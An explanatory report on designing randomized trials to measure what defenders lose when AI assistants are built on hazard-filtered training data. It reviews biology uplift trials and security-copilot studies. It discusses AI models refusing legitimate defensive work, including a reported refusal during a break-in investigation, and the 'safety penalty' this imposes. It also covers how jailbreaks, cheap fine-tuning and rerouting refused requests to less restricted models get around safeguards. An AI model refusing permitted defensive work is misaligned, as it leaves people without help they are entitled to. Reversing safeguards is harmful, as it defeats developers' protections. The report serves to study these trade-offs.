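# Randomized trials of what defenders lose when an AI assistant lacks hazardous knowledge

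## What would such a trial measure?

A randomized trial could measure how much slower, less accurate or less thorough people who do protective work become when their AI assistant lacks hazardous knowledge. Malware analysts, for example, take hostile software apart to find out what it does, and many of them now work with an AI assistant. Suppose an analyst investigating a break-in at a hospital finds a program that hides its code inside the memory of a harmless one. She gives the assistant a fragment and asks how the technique works and what traces to look for on the hospital's other machines. The assistant answers badly because its developer removed the documents that explain the technique from its training data, to keep the model from helping attackers, even though the analyst needs the same knowledge to stop one.

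Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmful and protective ends. For example, WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge, has questions on reverse genetics (rebuilding a virus from its genetic material) and viral vectors. Vaccine researchers routinely use both.

Hazard filtering means removing documents with dangerous dual-use knowledge from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. In one example, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat topics. Their strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small model also scored the documents flagged for the last phase of training,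 and the team kept those scored as harmless. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text.

The list included the word "pathogen". A list of words cannot separate a paper on making a virus more dangerous from a paper on detecting it, and O'Brien and colleagues say they chose to filter too much rather than too little. So there is reason to expect defenders to lose something. A filtered assistant is one built on a model trained this way, and its unfiltered counterpart is built identically except that the hazardous documents stayed in the training data.

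### Filtering and the other safeguards

Developers have other ways to keep hazardous knowledge from users. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, sort them by when they act. Some stop a capability from forming, some try to remove it after the main training, and some leave it in the model but restrict access to it.

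A refusal is a decision by a model or safety system not to answer, which is different from not knowing the answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the assistant's replies and block what looks dangerous. (Other classifiers filter training documents before the assistant exists.) Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that neither safeguard changes what the underlying model has learned, so a determined attacker may still extract that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safeguards. This also helps defenders, because a developer can relax a refusal or a classifier for a customer it trusts.

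Unlearning is further training that tries to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. One well-known method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject while holding the rest steady. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that a little extra training can rapidly undo unlearning, and that filtering resists longer. How much longer depends on the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as resistant as the post-training safeguards they tried. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested the removal of medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much text to reverse document filtering as to reverse RMU. Filtering individual words and phrases (tokens) raised that to 13 times.

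When a model refuses, the analyst can see that and turn to something else, but a model that lacks the knowledge may answer anyway. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from EleutherAI, the research group behind several of the filtered models, points out that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is of little use to an attacker even if it never refuses. Such a model is also of little use to a bomb-disposal officer, and its answers may not reveal this. When Rathi and Radford put medical questions to their filtered models, some replies were gibberish, but others were mostly coherent and entirely false. Those models were small, and a modern commercial assistant might admit ignorance more often, though this should not be assumed.

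### Why benchmark scores are not enough

Tests of filtering have so far mostly compared one model with another, with encouraging results. O'Brien and colleagues saw no drop in unrelated abilities. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering weapons-related text cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to a random-guessing baseline, while preserving beneficial capabilities.

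But tests on unrelated subjects can miss what defenders lose, because defenders work on related ones. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge and saw a slight loss in biology, a neighbouring subject, but none in more distant subjects. Maiwald and colleagues kept viral proteins out of the training data of specialised protein models, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, which is useful for tracking a virus as it changes. At 3 billion parameters, the average correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124 on viral proteins and held steady on the others. Most of the loss was in the retrovirus family, with almost none in the family that includes influenza. The loss also grew with model size, which suggests that small research models may understate the effect in large ones.

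None of this shows how much a person loses. An analyst with her own training, a search engine and colleagues may fill the gap in a minute, or she may believe a wrong answer and spend the afternoon on it. Measuring the loss requires observing defenders at work.

### Random assignment and the filtering loss

Comparing analysts who already use a filtered assistant with analysts who use an unfiltered one is not enough, because the two groups would probably differ in other ways. More skilled analysts may have sought out the unfiltered assistant, or their employers may give them harder cases. A researcher couldn't tell how much of any difference in results came from the assistant.

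A randomized trial deals with this by assigning people or tasks at random to different conditions, called arms. Here one arm would use the filtered assistant and the other its unfiltered counterpart. Random assignment balances skill, experience and motivation between the arms on average, along with traits that nobody thought to record. Any difference in results between the arms then reflects the effect of the assistant plus chance variation, which can be bounded statistically.

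Statisticians express the idea through potential outcomes. Each analyst has two possible scores on a task: *Y*(U), the score she would get with the unfiltered assistant, and *Y*(F), the score with the filtered one. Nobody can observe both for the same person on the same task, because once she has solved it she knows the answer. Random assignment makes each arm's average a fair estimate of what everyone would have scored under that condition, so the difference between the averages estimates

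mean of *Y*(U) − mean of *Y*(F).

That difference, measured among vetted defenders, is the filtering loss. A vetted defender is a professional whose identity and protective work someone has checked, such as a malware analyst at a known security firm or a vaccine researcher at a university. The loss has three parts: speed (how long the work takes, subtracted in the opposite order so that extra time counts as a loss), accuracy (how much of what the defender concludes is right) and completeness (how much she finds of what she should have found). In an invented example, if analysts with the unfiltered assistant average 50 minutes per program and get 80% of its functions right, and those with the filtered one average 60 minutes and 74%, the filtering loss is ten minutes and six percentage points.

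A trial should report the parts separately, because one can improve while another gets worse. An analyst who accepts a fluent but wrong answer finishes early, so a trial that measured only time would record a gain.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways in which AI trials can go wrong even with proper randomization, including model updates partway through and contamination, where participants use AI tools that their arm does not allow. In this trial, contamination would tend to hide the loss, because an analyst in the filtered arm who opens another chatbot gets back some of the missing knowledge.

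### How this differs from a misuse study

Most experience with such trials comes from uplift studies, experiments that measure how access to AI changes what people can do. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 of these studies. Fifteen were randomized trials that compared people who had access to a language model with a control group, and seven examined worst-case misuse in some way.

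A filtering-loss trial would use many of those methods to answer a different question. Misuse studies often recruit novices because people fear that AI will let the unskilled do what only specialists could do before. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for instance, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. A filtering-loss trial needs experts, whose own knowledge may make up for the assistant's gaps. It also gives every participant an assistant, either filtered or unfiltered. A comparison with internet search alone would measure how much AI helps a defender, which is much more than the filtered documents contribute. A filtered assistant could easily outperform internet search and still be considerably less useful to defenders than an unfiltered one.

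The worrying result in this trial would be that people with the filtered assistant do worse, whereas in a misuse study it is that people with AI do better. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that "uplift" implies improvement, while a treatment effect may be positive, negative or nil. "Treatment effect" therefore suits this trial better. The filtering loss could even be negative, meaning that people do better with the filtered assistant. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest models, filtering out viral proteins slightly improved one kind of structural prediction on non-viral proteins.

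### Is the loss worth measuring?

The people pressing hardest for measurement work in security, and so far their complaint is about refusals. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, argues that the field has measured only half of the risk, because it has counted how often models help attackers but mostly ignored how often the same safety mechanisms deny help to legitimate defenders. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of a security vendor, calls the defenders' loss a "safety penalty", because each refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand, while an attacker can pick a model without such limits and lose nothing. It reports second-hand that a cloud model refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in in July 2026, and that the company lost time switching to another model. Cisco Talos wants security teams to audit their refusal rates, and suggests software that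 detects a refusal and passes the request to a less restricted model.

The argument is stronger in one respect when applied to filtering. An audit of refusals would miss a filtered assistant's ignorance, and software that waits for a refusal would have nothing to detect. The developer also cannot lift the restriction for a trusted customer. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

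Nobody seems to have argued in print against running such a trial, but what supporters of filtering say does give a case for putting other work first. Their main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats filtering as promising, particularly for making these models harder to tamper with. A developer cannot recall a released model, but it can make up for defenders' loss later. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could connect its assistant to a database of dual-use information for trusted users only, since filtered models can still use such information when it is given to them. Maiwald and colleagues mention a training technique that confines the hazardous knowledge to a removable part of the model, so that the developer gets one version for the public and another for trusted users. If defenders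 can get the knowledge back on request, the loss is a problem of access, and virologists and malware analysts might have better uses for their scarce time than measuring it.

Little evidence supports the argument from access, though the argument is a serious one. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could use supplied information by asking them 1,000 questions, each accompanied by the abstract of the paper that held the answer. They designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. But an analyst with an unfamiliar program does not know which document she needs, and finding it may be most of the job.

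The benefit of filtering is also less certain than the case for waiting requires. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing time. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the text is the hard part, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. Researchers have estimated what filtering costs an attacker, but no one has estimated what defenders lose, so a developer weighing the two has to guess at the defenders' loss.

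### Has anyone run one?

Searches up to December 2026 found no published or registered trial that randomly assigns vetted defenders to either a filtered assistant or its unfiltered counterpart.

Some existing trials come close in either their participants or their arms. Security professionals have taken part in randomized studies. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* reports on 147 such professionals, and Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, compared analysts who had an AI agent to help sort suspicious emails with a control group. Bono's trial measures what an AI tool adds and does not involve filtering. The nearest candidate for similar arms is a misuse study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear)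 lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, three arms and two versions of Claude 3, one with the usual safety training and one trained only to be helpful. If each version had its own arm, the trial compared an assistant that refuses with one that mostly does not. That comparison isolates the effect of refusals but does not show what happens when the knowledge itself is missing.

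## How were the trials of AI help with biological misuse designed?

Most of these trials give novices either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone, and compare how far each group gets with work that resembles a step towards a biological weapon. A trial of what defenders lose when hazardous knowledge is filtered out could reuse much of this design. The results so far also show which kinds of outcome are sensitive enough to detect an effect.

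### The Active Site trial

The largest such trial in a physical laboratory ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, brought 153 novices into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and 81% were undergraduates.

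Participants attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. The team used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try again as often as they liked.

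The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. The AI arm could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, though the models may still have refused some requests because of their training. For the internet arm, the team blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages, on the network and on the laptops and phones it handed out. In both arms, it also blocked email and messaging and made discussion forums read-only, so that nobody could ask a person for help. Participants agreed not to study at home. In an exit survey, four people in the internet arm reported occasional outside use of AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, though people may under-report such use.

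All participants took the same four-hour course in using AI before they were randomly assigned to an arm, so a difference in training could not be mistaken for an effect of the tools. An independent statistician made the random draw at a time announced beforehand, using a program that took its starting value from a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check that nobody rigged it. Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial by publicly recording its design and main outcome before the first session. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before the analysts knew who had been in which arm.

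So few people succeeded that the planned statistical test no longer suited the data, and the team replaced it with an exact test. After the last session, the team also lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. The team made both changes before anyone unmasked the arms, so neither change could favour one arm. Trials that set new tasks for malware analysts will probably need the same freedom to make changes before unmasking.

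Each task had a success criterion and an easier milestone. In cell culture, for example, success meant keeping cells healthy through three rounds of growth, and the milestone was one round. Most measurements came from laboratory instruments, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which arm a sample came from.

### What the pass-or-fail outcome missed

The primary outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four of 77 people in the AI arm succeeded (5.2%), against five of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Far fewer people finished than the team had planned for, so the trial was underpowered. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two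 lucky participants could swing a result like this.

The individual tasks look a little better for AI:

| Task | AI arm succeeded | Internet arm succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap widened to 79.7% against 62.5% and became significant. The first comparison is more reliable because attendance came after random assignment, so the people who kept coming may differ between the arms.

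After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (if the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range). The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though there may be none, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

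The most useful result for a filtering-loss trial came from counting partial progress. The team broke the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the other arm completed the step. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site gives 16 of 17 in its own summary.) In a statistical model of the furthest step reached, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with AI started more of the tasks and got further before they failed, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure.

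Results from the 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so a few persistent people raise the results across the whole series. The analysis was also exploratory. Still, scoring individual steps would work well in trials with defenders. An analyst with a filtered assistant may reach the right verdict on a suspicious program but miss two of the places where it hid, and a trial that scored only verdicts would find no loss from filtering.

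In the molecular cloning task, the AI arm sent its first request for materials sooner than the internet arm, but it was no quicker to request the correct ones, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. If the team had measured only the time to the first request, AI would have appeared to speed up the work.

Two other features of the design would cause problems in a defender trial. First, participants chose which tasks to work on and could not start virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from isolating the effect of AI on any single task. Second, the team added new models as companies released them, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This makes sense for measuring what current AI can do for a novice, but in a filtering-loss trial it would replace the model being tested.

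### Novices at a computer

The results were quite different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers 57 novices who worked on eight sets of biology problems, some multiple-choice and some involving code, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Its main figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), so it exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so people with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often. This is consistent with the odds ratio, since an accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The effect is still large, and the tasks required knowledge and reasoning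 but no manual skill. Malware analysis and much of an outbreak investigation are also work of this kind.

The study used two designs. The team randomly assigned 47 people with a science background and some programming experience to one condition each, usually for one task. The other ten participants, who mostly had degrees in subjects such as English and psychology, alternated between working with AI and without it. Alternating requires fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. But the team fixed the order in advance instead of randomizing it, so participants could know which condition came next and prepare or hold back effort accordingly. A crossover design that randomizes the order for each person avoids this problem.

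Unlike the other problem sets, a long virology design task showed no real difference between people with AI, who scored 0.534, and people without it, who scored 0.582. The team had given everyone the published paper that the task was built around, and it suspects that this turned a search problem into a reading exercise. The evidence is weak, since only 15 people did the task and the instructions accidentally left out a section, but the explanation is plausible. It matters for defender trials because a filtered assistant lacks documents. If the organisers give every participant the document that holds the answer, they will have supplied what the filtering removed.

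Participants also submitted their best guess and their confidence in it every half hour. Both groups were overconfident. When people said they were 100% sure, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. A filtering-loss trial should collect the same reports, because a defender misled by an assistant's fluent wrong answer would probably report high confidence in a bad guess, and the half-hourly record would show when the defender began to believe it.

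The study is less convincing on refusals. It reports that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, a figure that treats people who mentioned no difficulty as having had none. The evidence came from participants' written comments. AI models sorted these into categories and put 22% of the participants without AI in the category for refusals by a model, even though they had no model to refuse them. A trial that must distinguish refusals from missing knowledge needs to count refusals in the system's logs.

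According to its discussion, plausible but wrong answers often worked better as a deterrent than outright refusals, because they can raise a user's confidence while leading her to a dead end. The researchers had attackers in mind, but such answers would mislead a vaccine researcher in the same way.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial, with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. All ten attempted the same routine task with bacteria, which took about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four of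 the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but the successes it describes add up to two.

With ten participants, the trial was too small to be conclusive. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which would have reduced any difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the trial as a pilot and draw lessons for the next one. Two of their recommendations directly concern defenders.

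In a trial of AI help with biological misuse, almost nobody in the control group should be able to finish the task, because a task that most people can do without AI leaves little room for AI to help. A trial of what defenders lose to filtering also needs room for a difference to show, but it should use tasks that defenders with the unfiltered assistant usually get mostly right, so that defenders with the filtered assistant can do worse.

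They also recommend cutting a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. This would have helped in the Active Site trial, where anyone stuck on cell culture never reached virus production. However, segmenting can keep a trial from measuring how errors compound. If a wrong answer leads an analyst to misread a program's first stage, much of the harm comes later, as she builds on the mistake. Giving her the correct result before the next segment prevents that later harm. A defender trial would probably need some segmented tasks, to locate the loss, and some uninterrupted ones, to see how large it grows.

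Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should give up on hypothesis testing and aim for rich description, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. That is reasonable for a ten-person study of novices but not for a study of filtering, because a developer can't learn from a description of how eight analysts used their assistants whether the loss is 2% or 20%. Descriptions are still worth collecting alongside the numbers, because they can reveal problems that no score would. Early volunteers at Los Alamos, for instance, reported that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none.

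### A trial of written attack plans

In the largest of these studies, by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and experts graded them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives the study's size as 527 participants in one place and 527 "usable red teams" in another. The 527 are probably people, since individuals seem to have written the plans, but the group sizes in the paper add up to 531.

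Each of the four domains had three groups. The first planned for a day with only public tools, such as a search engine, then returned on a second day to improve the plan with an unreleased AI model. The second planned without the model and did not return. The third had the model from the start. The design therefore gives separate estimates of how AI help affects writing a plan from scratch and improving an existing one. In at least one domain, the two effects were in opposite directions and both were statistically significant. Defenders do both kinds of work, and filtering could affect the two differently. For example, an outbreak investigator may ask an assistant to draft a testing plan or to check one she has already written.

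The second estimate doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because nobody came back on the second day to improve a plan without the model. The improvement therefore combines the effect of AI with the effect of four more hours and a night's sleep. A defender trial that gave everyone the filtered assistant first and the unfiltered one second would have the same flaw, because improvement from practice would look like a loss from filtering. The paper calls the study a randomized controlled trial but doesn't describe random assignment, only an attempt to balance earlier experience with AI across the groups.

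The grading is the part of the design worth copying, because it covers accuracy and completeness, two of the three parts of the filtering loss. It leaves out only speed. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of every phase on 11-point scales, and an extra expert stepped in when two scores differed by three or more points.

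The team also fixed in advance how much help would count as material. A difference had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, span at least 10% of the scale, and appear in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met the rule, and the biological ones showed the least cause for concern. A filtering-loss trial needs such a rule even more, because developers and defenders will disagree about how much loss is tolerable, and they should debate this before they see the data.

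According to the paper, experts were excluded because they could already plan an attack, which would make it hard to separate their own skill from the model's help, and because developers' safety policies focus on whether AI creates *new* attackers. Neither reason applies to a trial with defenders.

### Trials with experts

Only a few misuse trials have included experts, and they are small. OpenAI ran the best-known one in early 2024. According to the table of earlier work in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 50 experts and 50 students worked on biological tasks with either the web alone or the web and GPT-4, including a research version of the model. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Elsewhere, the same paper says OpenAI's evaluation had no control group, but the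 table is more likely to be right because it lists statistical tests that compare two groups. Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3, with 30 experts and three arms, also found no significant benefit.

These trials don't show that experts lose nothing when an assistant lacks knowledge. Anthropic's trial split 30 people among three arms, so each had about ten if the split was even, and differences between groups of ten experts mostly reflect who is in them. The models are also very old by now. More important, both trials compared AI with no AI. If removing the whole assistant makes no detectable difference in a trial of that size, removing part of its knowledge won't either, even where the true loss is large enough to matter.

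In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets that allowed the comparison. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices averaged 0.277 and the experts 0.222. But the comparison was uneven, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts served as a benchmark and none of them worked with AI, so the study doesn't show how much an assistant helps an expert, or how much of that help filtering would remove.

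Hong and colleagues give a reason to expect experts to behave differently from novices. Someone who knows the field can ask a precise question, notice a wrong answer and fit a good one into her work, whereas a novice often can't tell a good answer from a wrong one. On this view, experts gain more than novices from a good assistant and suffer less from a bad one. Smaller losses for experts would support the case for filtering, but this advantage may disappear when filtering removes knowledge that the expert also lacks. A virologist asks an assistant about things she doesn't know, and on an unfamiliar virus family she may be no better than a student at spotting an invented detail. Nobody has tested this possibility, which is a good reason to include some tasks outside each defender's speciality.

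Anthropic uses uplift trials to help decide whether a model is safe to release. In 2025 it ran trials on novices, with eight to ten people per condition. According to the Threshold Exceedance paper's summary, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the controls, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Later system cards (a developer's published safety reports on its models) address harder questions. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes separate tests by experts and a virology uplift trial aimed at ASL-4, the safety level above the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two uplift trials, on virology protocols and creative biology. It also says that confidently ruling out the most dangerous capabilities is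 getting harder, partly because models now approach or exceed high scores on the tests meant to rule out those capabilities.

During training, Anthropic saves several versions of a model, some with the usual safety training and some "helpful-only" versions without it, and its overall assessment takes in the best score that any version achieved. This is a sensible precaution when the aim is to find the most a model could do for an attacker, but it would not suit a filtering-loss trial. The best of five scores is usually higher than the best of two by luck alone, so if a developer had saved more versions of the unfiltered model than of the filtered one, comparing the best of each would tend to show a filtering loss even if filtering had no effect. The organisers should name one version for each arm before the trial begins.

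### Which parts carry over?

The parts that protect any trial from bias or error carry over best. Most of what has to go suits only the misuse question.

| Design element | Carries over? | In a filtering-loss trial |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw by an outsider, from a public source | Unchanged | Outsiders can check that neither the developer nor its critics fixed the arms |
| Public record of outcomes and analysis plan | Unchanged | Repairs remain possible until the analysts learn who was in which arm |
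| The same AI training for everyone before the draw | Unchanged | Skill with assistants stays balanced between the arms |
| Furthest step reached, beside pass or fail | Unchanged | Catches a loss that leaves the final verdict intact |
| Best guess and confidence every half hour | Unchanged | Shows when a defender starts to believe a wrong answer |
| Expert ratings of accuracy and completeness | Unchanged | The organisers add a measure of speed |
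| Blocks on outside AI tools | Needs altering | Both arms need them, since either could borrow the missing knowledge |
| Safety classifiers switched off | Needs altering | Both assistants need the same refusal settings, and the logs must count refusals |
| Each person works in two conditions | Needs altering | The order is random and every condition gets a fresh task |
| Tasks that almost no control can finish | Needs altering | Professionals with the unfiltered assistant should mostly succeed, with room to do worse |
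| Tasks in independent segments | Needs altering | Some tasks run without a break, so that early mistakes can do their damage |
| A fixed rule for how much help matters | Needs altering | The rule states how much *loss* matters |
| One-sided test for a benefit from AI | Needs altering | The analysis must be able to show a loss |
| Novices, with a ceiling on experience | Fails | Vetted defenders take their place |
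| Internet-only group as the comparison | Fails | It measures the value of the whole assistant |
| New models added partway, or the best of several versions | Fails | One matched pair stays fixed throughout |
| Key document handed to everyone | Fails | It gives back what the filter removed |
| Expert help for anyone who is stuck | Fails | The helper fills the gap that the trial is trying to measure |

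## How much does AI help working professionals in randomized trials?

The help that an AI assistant gives professionals is a rough upper limit on what they lose when hazardous knowledge is filtered out of the assistant. If it saves an analyst half an hour and then loses some of its knowledge, she should lose at most that half hour, because she can still do the work without it. In the trials so far, AI's effect has ranged from slowing professionals down to halving the time a task takes.

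### IT administrators

Microsoft has run the trials closest to defensive security work. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, tested Microsoft's Security Copilot on people who manage an organisation's user accounts and devices. They recruited freelancers through an online marketplace. Of the 181 who completed the tasks, 93 had worked in device management for no more than a year, and only 20 for over five.

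Bono and Xu simulated a small organisation with its own accounts, devices, policies and sign-in records. All participants had the usual administration software, and a random half also had Copilot. Both groups had to work out why sign-ins had failed, explain how a policy would affect users, and diagnose devices that broke the organisation's rules. Some questions were multiple-choice, some asked participants to select every correct option, and three required written answers. A language model graded the written answers by counting how many facts from a fixed list each contained.

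Copilot users scored 6.97 out of 11 on average and the control group 5.18, so Copilot improved accuracy by about 35%. It also cut the time by an estimated 30%, from 63 minutes to 44. People who give up on a hard question finish early, which makes a less accurate group look fast. Bono and Xu therefore fitted a line to the control group's times and scores, and used it to predict how long that group would have needed to match the Copilot users' accuracy. This method assumes that control participants would have scored higher if they had spent longer, but on the multiple-choice questions, slower control participants scored lower. A filtering-loss trial that makes this adjustment should also report the raw times.

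The benefit depended heavily on the type of question. In their written answers, Copilot users reported about two and a half times as many of the listed facts and, after the adjustment, took 61% less time. On the multiple-choice questions, their gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, and they took 25% longer, mostly because of the first question, where they seem to have been learning the tool.

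Participants in both groups could use other AI tools, and a quarter of the control group said they had. The trial therefore measures what Copilot adds to the tools people already use, which is probably less than the total help they get from AI.

### Phishing triage

In Bono's 2025 trial, 167 security analysts each classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious, and an AI agent had already judged them. The control group saw the emails in random order. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had judged malicious placed first. A third group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts, and did not know that an AI had ordered them.

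Analysts with the agent went through the whole queue in 11% less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.47). The headline result, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, is a calculation for conditions that nobody in the trial worked under. Bono assumed that analysts read only the emails the agent flagged, that the agent made no mistakes, and that about 12% of the emails were malicious. At that rate, an analyst without the agent has to read eight or nine emails to come across a malicious one. Skipping the harmless emails accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%. If 20% of the emails are malicious and the agent makes mistakes at a realistic rate, the figure falls from 6.5 to 3.1.

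Filtering could reduce either kind of help. An agent that no longer recognised some phishing technique would explain it badly and leave emails that used it among those nobody reads.

### A vendor testing its own product

Microsoft had already tested Security Copilot on security incidents. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 149 novices worked about 26% faster with it. The survey also notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that the trial was unblinded and not peer reviewed. According to Bono and Xu, Copilot raised the quality of novices' work by 35% in that trial, but that of professionals' work by only 7%. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security teams, reports that experts were about 26% *slower* on one response task, and seems to draw on the same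 trial. Vetted defenders are more like the experts than the novices, so they may have less help to lose than the novices' results suggest.

Microsoft's other trials also tested a product that it sells. Copilot is best at collecting and summarising records held in Microsoft's own systems, and the IT administrators' tasks were mostly this kind of work. The results may be accurate for those tasks, but they probably overstate how much AI helps with security work in general.

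Microsoft has also studied security teams in their daily work, without random assignment. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not. The data covered 95,522 incidents, all resolved within 12 hours. In the third month after adoption, the adopters' resolution times were 30% shorter relative to the other group's. That result was barely statistically significant (P = 0.049), and the first two months showed no clear effect.

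The organisations also chose whether to adopt Copilot. A security team with a growing budget might buy Copilot and also hire more analysts, then work faster because of the new analysts. Bono and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the buyers were probably the organisations with the most to gain. The 30% matches the time saving in the IT administrator trial, but both figures are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

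Two papers describe studies of people doing security work with AI, but neither reports a randomized comparison. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Incident summaries that an AI wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors, while those that analysts wrote with AI help took less effort and were easier to read. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) draws on records of 48 people who used a language model while reverse-engineering software, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Reverse engineering is the core of a malware analyst's job.

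### Experienced software developers

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and sells no coding tools, has run two trials with software developers. For the first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers proposed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

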